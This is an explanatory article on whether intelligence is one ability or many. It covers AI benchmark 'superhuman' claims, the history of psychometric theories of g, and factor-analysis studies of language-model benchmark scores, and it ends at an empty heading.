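# Is intelligence one thing or many, and do benchmarks mislead when they show AI as superhuman?

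## What is the argument that "superhuman" AI is an illusion of the tests?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with standardised tests, and the newest systems outscore people on many of them. Some observers take these scores as a sign that AI is overtaking human intelligence. Critics argue that intelligence has many dimensions and that the tests cover only a few, so AI appears "superhuman" only because of which tests were chosen. Many of them add that AI is a different kind of mind, and that its makers would do better to make use of the difference than to try to match human performance.

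### Benchmarks, human baselines and superhuman scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies, because nobody can test a system on every input it might meet. Researchers instead choose a reasonably representative set of examples and treat performance on it as evidence about performance elsewhere. The results can affect the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that a 1987 speech benchmark from the US Defense Department's research agency showed the best AI of the day doing no better than simple statistical methods, and helped bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network's clear win on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images,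 set off the present boom.

Superhuman performance on a benchmark is a score above a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on that benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields answer about 70% correctly, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The launch announcement for OpenAI's latest flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 96.0%. Astra's performance is therefore superhuman relative to those experts on those questions.

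Whether an AI seems superhuman on a test depends on which people it is compared with. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the human testers were untrained members of the general public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task, and that each task in the final set was solved by at least two of them. This is partly because the designers removed the tasks that fewer than two people had solved. The human score of 100% is therefore the group's combined result, and it doesn't require any one person to have solved every task. The best AI system in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) scored 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI now reports 95.0% for Astra. That is below the group's combined score, but it could well be above what a typical tester would score alone.

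For this reason *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark quality, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark's makers report human performance and explain how they measured it, including whether the people were average or expert. Common usage is looser. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) calls scores "superhuman" when a system beats average human accuracy, which is a lower bar than the expert baseline for GPQA Diamond. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the term vague. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a review of language tests, found flaws in data and method that favoured the machines, and concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. It acknowledged that it could not show that people were still better either.

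### The linear model of intelligence

A superhuman score measures performance on one benchmark. People who infer a superhuman mind from it usually rely on the linear model of intelligence, which places all minds on one line from less to more intelligent. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, contrasts two versions of this line. The everyday version runs from the village idiot to Einstein. In the version he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right.

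Forecasters like the model because it turns a hard question into one about position and speed. Their forecasts depend heavily on the spacing along the line. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an example in which one might expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day, leaving people almost no time to prepare.

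Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measured AI progress by school level, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. A critique in Lawfare describes that comparison as the baseline of his forecast and calls it a leap of faith. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

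Forecasting AI progress by drawing a straight line through past models requires knowing how far apart minds are in intelligence, as well as how they rank. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* explains the difference with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The ranking is sound, but extrapolating from the size of the steps would give wrong answers. In the same way, a person could accept that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a mouse and still deny that a line through past AI models can predict when AI will reach the next level.

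People who use the linear model know that a mind can be strong in some abilities and weak in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that the futurist Ray Kurzweil places "narrow" AI below people on the scale, even though it equals or beats them at a particular function, because people can do so many more things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that many machines and animals are already superhuman in narrow domains. Both writers count breadth when they place a mind on the line. The critics must therefore show that no single position can represent such a mixture of abilities, and a few examples of things AI does badly are not enough to show that.

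### The argument, step by step

The critics seldom lay out their case in full. Its parts fit together as follows:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, such as reasoning, memory, perception and social understanding.
2. Benchmarks sample only a few of those dimensions.
3. A superhuman score therefore shows superiority only on the sample.
4. The general claim that an AI is "smarter than humans" is therefore false or meaningless.
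5. AI is therefore better built and used as a different kind of mind than as an imitation of ours.

The argument begins with factual claims and ends with a recommendation, and a reader can accept the earlier steps without accepting the rest.

The least controversial part of the argument is that intelligence has several dimensions, at least as a description of what minds do. Romero and colleagues, for example, rate test questions on 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge. People's abilities are uneven too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that AI looks lopsided partly because we measure it against ourselves, although evolution gave us flexible reasoning but a skull that limits how much we can store. None of this shows whether the dimensions vary independently.

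Some people who build and study benchmarks agree that they cover little ground. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* calls for more numerous and more diverse benchmarks. It also suggests that AI systems remain poor at continual learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark exists for it. Developers optimise for what they can score, so AI systems may end up weak at abilities that benchmarks don't test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further, arguing that many established benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure and mislead the public into thinking AI is becoming more "human-like".

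Narrow coverage and faulty measurement are separate problems, and they support different conclusions. Kearns lists several ways a score can mismeasure even the ability being tested: the test questions may have leaked into the training data, the answer key may contain errors, or changing only the names in an arithmetic problem may shift the result drastically. If the score is inflated, the system may not be superhuman even at the thing tested. The five-step argument would still hold if the benchmark had none of these faults, as long as it covered only part of intelligence.

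Critics who make this argument often leave a premise unstated, namely that ability in mathematics does not tend to come with other abilities. If it does, a high mathematics score is evidence of those abilities too. This question is central to *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson notes that the people who learn mathematics best tend to learn many other hard things well, so a country that chose people for its most important jobs by their mathematical ability might do quite well. But he bets that an AI with superhuman mathematics and coding would not learn most other jobs far more easily, and would still take decades to spread through the economy. He treats this as an estimate on which others can reasonably differ. Someone who expects mathematical ability to come with other abilities can accept that benchmarks are few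 and narrow, and still see a superhuman score as evidence of something broader.

Critics who reject the phrase "smarter than humans" may mean that it is meaningless, in which case no future AI could make it true, or that it is false of particular systems, in which case a better system could make it true. The pseudonymous writer Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, leans towards the first view. Expertium asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the same system could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. Expertium argued that no human has such a profile, so a one-dimensional scale cannot fit both people and AI. One reader replied that another company's recent model had just managed the 269 words, and that AI would probably go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost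 everything in under five years, in which case a single scale would work well enough. Expertium thought the scale would be a poor description even then. Counting AI failures cannot settle whether having many dimensions rules out an overall ranking, because that is a question of logic.

Romero and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people, but they still want to compare AI with humans, one capability at a time. They define the difficulty level of a question as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With B set at 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer has level 3. An AI system receives separate levels for reasoning, knowledge, and so on, so "above human level"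 has a definite meaning on these scales even though intelligence has many parts. The researchers estimate the world-population figures by asking a language model to extrapolate from smaller human samples, which is an obvious weak point. On these scales, current AI stands higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other dimensions.

The closing recommendation is largely independent of the rest of the argument. Critics who liken AI to a smart squid support it, as do economists who favour machines unlike us. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) objects to celebrating systems that beat people while working alone, and warns of dangers in evaluation aimed at replacing humans. Someone who believes that AI will surpass people at everything could share that worry, while a person who finds "smarter than humans" an empty phrase could still want machines that copy human work, because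 customers pay for that work.

### Kevin Kelly's essay of 2017

Technology writer Kevin Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) is an early full statement of the case against superhuman AI. Kelly names five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon and counters each with a claim of his own.

| Assumption that Kelly rejects | Kelly's claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
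| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds will not be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| Superintelligence, once it exists, can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires |

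Kelly supports the first claim with animals. He argues that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and science has no evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where thousands of acorns are, which no person could do, but has other abilities much weaker than ours. Kelly expects AI to develop similarly, into many specialised minds that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman. He compares this with flight, which inventors first attempted with flapping wings but achieved with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying unknown in nature.

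He doubts general-purpose minds because of an engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything, so a do-it-all system will lose to specialised ones. He also asks why the maximum possible intelligence should be far above ours. He argues against the hope that superintelligence will solve our problems quickly, because cancer and ageing require experiments on living cells, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

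Kelly's essay barely mentions benchmarks. He argues that because minds vary, "smarter than humans" is an empty phrase, and from there that AI's alienness will be its chief asset. Later critics added the argument about tests, once AI systems had begun to beat people on many of them. Kelly also predicts that no single entity will do everything we do better than we do. This fits poorly with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because the prediction has a clear meaning and events could refute it.

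One of Kelly's factual claims is now out of date. In 2017 he found no evidence that AI performance was doubling at any regular interval. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks these systems could complete, measured in human working time, was doubling about every seven months. This does not refute his first claim, because task length is not the same as intelligence.

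Early readers disagreed about Kelly's essay. A writer in The New Atlantis endorsed it, adding that dogs read human tone and gesture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools in ways that dogs cannot. The writer conceded that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, but did not think this undermined the argument. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), argued that the essay was unconvincing and that machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass ours eventually. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

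The question has resurfaced in late 2026 because scores on several hard benchmarks are approaching the maximum. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" both FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, responded to Astra by declaring that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick has long described such systems as "jagged", meaning superhuman in some narrow domains and unreliable in others. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed about his new book on benchmarks, considers the tests fundamentally broken but repairable.

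## Is human intelligence one ability or several?

People who do well on one mental test, such as a mathematics test, tend to do well on others. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why. Some think a single general ability influences all the scores, while others think many separate abilities overlap or help one another develop.

### Spearman's finding

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's cleverness with the sharpness of their senses. He tested how well 24 children at a village school in Berkshire could tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights. At a preparatory school, he tested 33 boys on musical notes and obtained their examination results in Classics, French, English and mathematics, which he adjusted for age. The school also gave him a ranking of musical talent for the boys who took music lessons.

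A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. At the preparatory school every correlation was positive, from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between musical talent and telling notes apart. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold.

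Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental tasks correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on one common function. Psychologists now call the corresponding statistical factor the general factor, or g. He also claimed that whatever the school subjects had in common was identical to whatever the senses had in common. His evidence was thin. Among the village children, the average correlation between intelligence and the senses was 0.38, and correcting it for measurement error raised it to 1.01, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. He acknowledged that his theory needed far more evidence to be accepted as a general principle.

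Much more evidence for the positive correlations has since arrived, including from places where schooling and culture differ greatly from Spearman's England. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, by Warne and Burningham, used existing test data from nonindustrialised countries. UVU, the Utah university where they did the work, reports that g appeared in 94 of the 97 data sets, although they had deliberately chosen samples in which they thought it least likely. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador, and all 55 correlations were positive. Wilson (2023) reviewed 57 studies of whether tests relate to the underlying abilities in the same way across cultures, and found strong support for the view that they do. People in different cultures may still mean different things by "intelligence", and Fradera, writing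 about the 31-nation study for the British Psychological Society, reports that Warne and Burningham doubt anyone will settle that disagreement.

### How factor analysis produces one factor

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising many correlations with a few underlying variables, called factors. For example, the last column of the table comes from fitting a single factor to Spearman's correlations between four school subjects.

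| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Loading on the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.77 |

The method assumes that each boy's score in a subject has two parts, one that depends on g and one specific to the subject. A subject's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two subjects can correlate only through g, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings.

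This makes it possible to work out the loadings from the correlations. Multiplying the correlation of Classics with French by that of Classics with English, and dividing by that of French with English, leaves the square of the loading for Classics:

(0.83 × 0.78) / 0.67 = 0.97

The loading is therefore about 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.93 with French and mathematics, and 0.92 with English and mathematics. One factor fits well because these estimates nearly agree. A computer then finds the four loadings that come closest to reproducing all six correlations. Multiplying the loadings for French and mathematics, for instance, gives 0.86 × 0.77 = 0.66, and the observed correlation is 0.67. All six correlations calculated this way are within 0.03 of the observed ones.

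Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the differences between pupils in that subject that g accounts for. Here it runs from 59% for mathematics to 90% for Classics. These figures are unusually high, perhaps because one school taught and examined all four subjects. In modern sets of tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a test, though *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60%. The rest reflects narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and measurement error.

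One factor would fit badly if the subjects fell into separate clusters. For example, the table would need two factors if Classics correlated strongly with French, and English with mathematics, but neither pair correlated with the other. Spearman found mild clustering. Two Latin exercises correlated with each other at 0.66 and two French exercises at 0.71, but Latin correlated with French at only 0.59 on average. He calculated that about a quarter of what the two exercises in each language had in common was not shared with the exercises in the other language.

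The discovery is that the correlations between tests are all positive, which nothing in the mathematics guarantees. When they are, factor analysis will always produce a general factor, g. But researchers can also "rotate" the factors into endless other sets that reproduce the correlations equally well, and some of these contain no general factor. To choose among the sets, they need evidence beyond the correlations.

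### Carroll's three strata

As researchers gave people more varied tests, they found that g alone could not explain all the correlations. Two tests of spatial ability, for example, usually correlate more strongly with each other than their correlations with g would imply. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with seven separate primary abilities, but his tests of those abilities correlated with one another and produced a strong general factor.

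John Carroll, another American psychologist, found room for both. In 1993 he published an analysis of more than 460 datasets of test scores, school marks and ratings of competence. Factor analysis of the tests in such data gives narrow abilities. The narrow abilities correlate, so a second round of factor analysis groups them into broad ones, and a third round gives a general factor. Carroll called these levels strata:

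- Stratum I contains many narrow abilities.
- Stratum II contains eight broad abilities: fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills), memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval of ideas from memory, and two kinds of speed.
- Stratum III contains g alone.

This scheme's main strength is the amount of data behind it, and it has guided the design of many later tests. Its middle level is less secure. Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard argued in 2005 that verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities describe the data better than Carroll's list does. Carroll built on John Horn and Raymond Cattell's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence. Horn and Cattell accepted the broad abilities but denied that a general factor lay behind them. They thought these abilities correlate because it is hard to test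 only one at a time.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, rejects the idea of one general ability. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) and later books, he described eight relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalist. He identified them using eight criteria rather than correlations between test scores. The criteria include whether brain damage can destroy an ability while sparing others, whether the ability has its own evolutionary history and course of development, and whether some prodigies or savants excel at it alone.

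Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is popular with teachers, but many psychologists reject it. Some object to using the word "intelligence" for what most people would call athletic or musical talent. A more serious objection is that several of the supposedly independent intelligences correlate. Gardner attributes the correlations to the tests, which share a format and all require language and logic. His critics answer that standard test batteries also include spatial puzzles, and that even simple reaction times correlate with scores on them.

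Spearman's data already raised a difficulty for the idea that musical intelligence is independent. Among his music pupils, musical talent correlated at 0.63 with Classics but at only 0.40 with the ability to tell notes apart. He also noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, but that this did not contradict the correlation, since a tendency allows for exceptions. Savants can be exceptions in the same way. Gardner's cases of brain damage are good evidence that different abilities rely on different parts of the brain, but parts that can fail separately may still tend to be strong or weak together in healthy people.

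### Thomson's overlapping abilities

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, accepted Spearman's correlations but used dice to show that they could arise without any general ability. Each die stood for a small ability, each "test" was a set of dice, and a boy's score was the total thrown. Two tests correlated if some of the same dice counted towards both. The correlation was the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test. For example, two tests with 20 and 21 dice shared five, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

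Thomson built ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 each counted towards five at most, so the tests had no general factor. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's own statistical check for a general factor. Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, 19 dice common to all of them. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand boys to tell them apart.

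Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because he had shown only that Spearman's method could not settle the question. He later went further, proposing that each test draws a random sample from a large stock of mental "bonds" and calling the general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that the bonds are general ability cut into pieces. If one test draws on a share p of all the bonds and another on a share q, the expected correlation between them is √(pq), or √p × √q. This is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's model. Tredoux adds that Thomson never explained how a mind would break a problem into bond-sized parts and combine the answers. The algebra is sound, but it shows that the two models predict the same correlations, which was Thomson's original point. Tredoux's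 reading also fits the random version much better than it fits Thomson's 1916 dice example, in which no die contributed to more than half the tests.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarised other objections to Thomson, made by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. If overlap explained the correlations, similar tests should correlate most. Yet repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating one backwards, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Overlap also implies that brain damage should weaken many abilities at once, but some patients lose very specific ones.

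Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) nevertheless revived Thomson's idea in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that nobody seems able to build a test that measures strictly one ability. Some overlap between tests is therefore hard to avoid, whether or not it explains the whole pattern.

### Abilities that help one another grow

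Van der Maas and colleagues prefer an explanation called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. The researchers compare this to a group of lakes. If some lakes did better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of fish, an ecologist would not have to assume a hidden "lake factor", because the parts of each lake could be supporting one another.

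Their model borrows an equation that biologists use for interacting species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability and aᵢ is its speed of growth. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows near the limit, and the second adds the help from the other abilities. Growth stops when an ability reaches its own limit plus the help it receives, xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. With 16 abilities, a typical limit of 3 and every M set at 0.05, a typical ability levels off at 12 because the weak help from the 15 others adds up.

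The researchers then simulated 1,000 people under different assumptions. When the limits were unrelated and abilities did not help one another, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When a person's limits were correlated, as they would be if everyone had a general ability, the abilities correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted the data. The researchers got almost the same result when the limits were unrelated but the abilities helped one another. They also reproduced a hierarchy like Carroll's by making the help stronger within four groups of abilities than between them.

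Mutualism could explain why test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, since under this model the abilities have not yet had time to influence one another. But it also implies that the general factor should strengthen as children grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this prediction on the scores of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened slightly up to about age ten, but much or all of that change seemed to come from differences in the number of tests at each age. The study did not confirm mutualism, though it reports important limitations.

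### What g does not say

All these explanations concern differences between people. Factor analysis uses only those differences, so it cannot reveal how any one mind works. If everyone had exactly the same level of general ability, the general factor would disappear from the data, though the ability would still be there. For the same reason, the figure of 40 to 50% does not mean that g makes up nearly half of anyone's mind. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes how the theory of general intelligence treats a statistic about groups as something inside each person. That interpretation may be correct, but it requires separate evidence. In the mutualism model, two people can have the same overall score because one has an exceptional memory and the other is exceptionally good with language, with no common ingredient behind both scores.

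The existence of g in humans does not show that the same factor would rank other species or machines. A general factor among mice, which Fradera mentions, would rank mice against each other, not against people. The abilities of AI systems may also be correlated, but only scores from many AI systems can show that. Human abilities could be correlated because people have similar brains or grow up through similar stages. A machine built differently might not share that pattern, so the human correlation is only weak evidence about AI.

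Human intelligence can be described, to some extent, as both one ability and several. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* observes that most researchers accept a hierarchy with a general factor, g, at the top as a description of test scores, but still disagree about what g is. A single score would hide differences among the broad abilities below g. Fluid intelligence peaks at around age 20 and then slowly declines, while crystallised intelligence holds steady or rises through adulthood. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) adds that specific abilities improve long-term predictions about people's lives beyond those based on g alone.

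This still allows people to do much better on one test than on another. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.7, so that g accounts for 49% of the variation in scores on each, and have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, people who beat about 98% of the population on one test will, on average, beat about 84% on the other, but roughly one in eight of them will score below average there.

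## Do AI systems have one general ability or many?

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because correlations among people cannot show how abilities go together in machines. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and this pattern is stronger than among people. A single factor typically accounts for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the differences between models. But these studies compare models only with one another, and a model can outscore the others on every test while remaining far below people on some of them.

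### Factor studies of language models

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample and found one general factor, with a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing beneath it. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallised intelligence and they saw little sign of fluid intelligence.

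Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide the number of factors to keep, since different rules can give different numbers. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) mentions a study of 60 models that found eight factors. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors found in random data of the same size.

Most of the 2026 studies found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on many models. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Zhu used a July 2026 copy of the same company's leaderboard, which by then included four benchmarks modelled on paid professional work. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, and the professional benchmarks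 did not form a separate one. Kearns studied tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. One factor dominated again, although parallel analysis kept five.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with about 66% of the variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Leading factor with 72% of the shared variation |
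| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Leading component with 90% of the variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Leading component with 79% of the variation |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because only Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to a single test. Still, all are well above the 40 to 50% that g typically accounts for in people.

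### Model size and release date

Larger and newer models tend to do better on every test, which would be enough to produce positive correlations between test scores. Similarly, if a psychologist gave the same tests to children aged four to sixteen, the scores would yield a strong general factor mainly because older children do better at everything. The psychologist would have to adjust for age to find out how abilities correlate among children of the same age. Several researchers have made the equivalent adjustment for AI models.

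Kearns adjusted for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The average correlation between tasks then fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

He also replaced ordinary factor analysis with a model in which each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters. In this model, scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens out near the maximum. He then found three sizeable factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgements such as recognising sarcasm, and keeping track of several steps.

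Kearns concludes that the general factor found in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but his results do not establish this. When he used the S-shaped curve without any information about size, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone had split up the dominant factor. Adding size barely changed the split, though it did give a better balance between fit and simplicity. The full model also predicted scores on left-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

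Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, the leading component's share fell from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, but every correlation remained positive. Zhu found a similar drop, from about 75% to 60% of the shared variation. Adjusting for the computing power used in training made little further difference. Steady progress over time therefore makes the general factor look larger than it is, but doesn't fully explain it.

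The part that does come from size and date still shows that developers have been improving many abilities at once. It doesn't show whether they are improving one underlying ability or many separate ones. Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's results for schoolboys left the same question open. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies tune them to well-known benchmarks. Either practice could make scores rise together without a common ability causing it.

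### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor strengthened and then weakened. On his five benchmarks, the leading component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released over the next six months. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, among models released after September 2024. He attributes the peak to every company taking the same approach at the time, building larger models and training them on more data. Companies then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering or to use tools such as code interpreters.

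The evidence for a decline is weak. The two periods compared on five benchmarks had seven models each, and the last period had only four. Krakauer reports that no second factor passed parallel analysis in any period where he could apply it. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As scores approach the maximum, models have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if their abilities are as closely related as before.

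Krakauer also looked at what remained of the scores after he subtracted the leading component. The remainders for competition mathematics (MATH) and doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) tended to rise and fall together, as did those for school arithmetic (GSM8K) and writing code (HumanEval). But 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, and he took this as a sign that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. The subtraction itself is a simpler explanation for most of this. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the component he subtracted, so each model's remainders must nearly cancel out. When the remainders from five tests cancel out, their correlations average about −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists. The average in Krakauer's data was −0.24. The grouping of the benchmarks may still be real, but the negative correlations are not good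 evidence of a trade-off.

### Related models and similar tests

Many of the models in these samples are close relatives, so the samples are less informative than their size suggests. The leaderboard that Kearns used had more than 4,500 models but only 64 distinct architectures. Zhu's 96 rows are configurations, so the same model can appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates abilities for whole families of models, and it still found that ability on BIG-Bench Hard correlated at more than 0.5 with ability on MATH and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The positive correlations are therefore not just a result of counting near-copies many times.

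The tests may also be too alike. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor studies need tests covering most or all relevant aspects of intelligence. It adds that psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and that AI may need a different one. If every benchmark involves reading a text and producing a short answer, scores may correlate partly because of that shared format.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in several categories. The median correlation between scores was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so similarity between benchmarks seems to explain only a small part of the correlation. But every category consists of tasks that somebody thought worth turning into an AI benchmark. Epoch AI also cautions in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that comparing models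 released years apart inflates the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

Some pairs of tests hardly correlate. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04, though few models had scores on both. Kearns found a correlation of 0.11 between judging whether statements about sports are plausible and working out who is lying in a logic puzzle. The data covered more than 4,000 models, so the low correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. When the puzzles were images, scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Only ten models took the test, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

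Zhu tested whether one number is enough. He hid the scores on one benchmark, summarised the other eleven with either one factor or three, and used the summary to predict the hidden scores. Three factors did better on average, so a single factor misses some real information, but not much. The improvement in squared error was 0.037, on a scale where the total variation in each benchmark is 1, and it appeared only with the simpler prediction methods, which were also the most accurate.

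### The Epoch Capabilities Index

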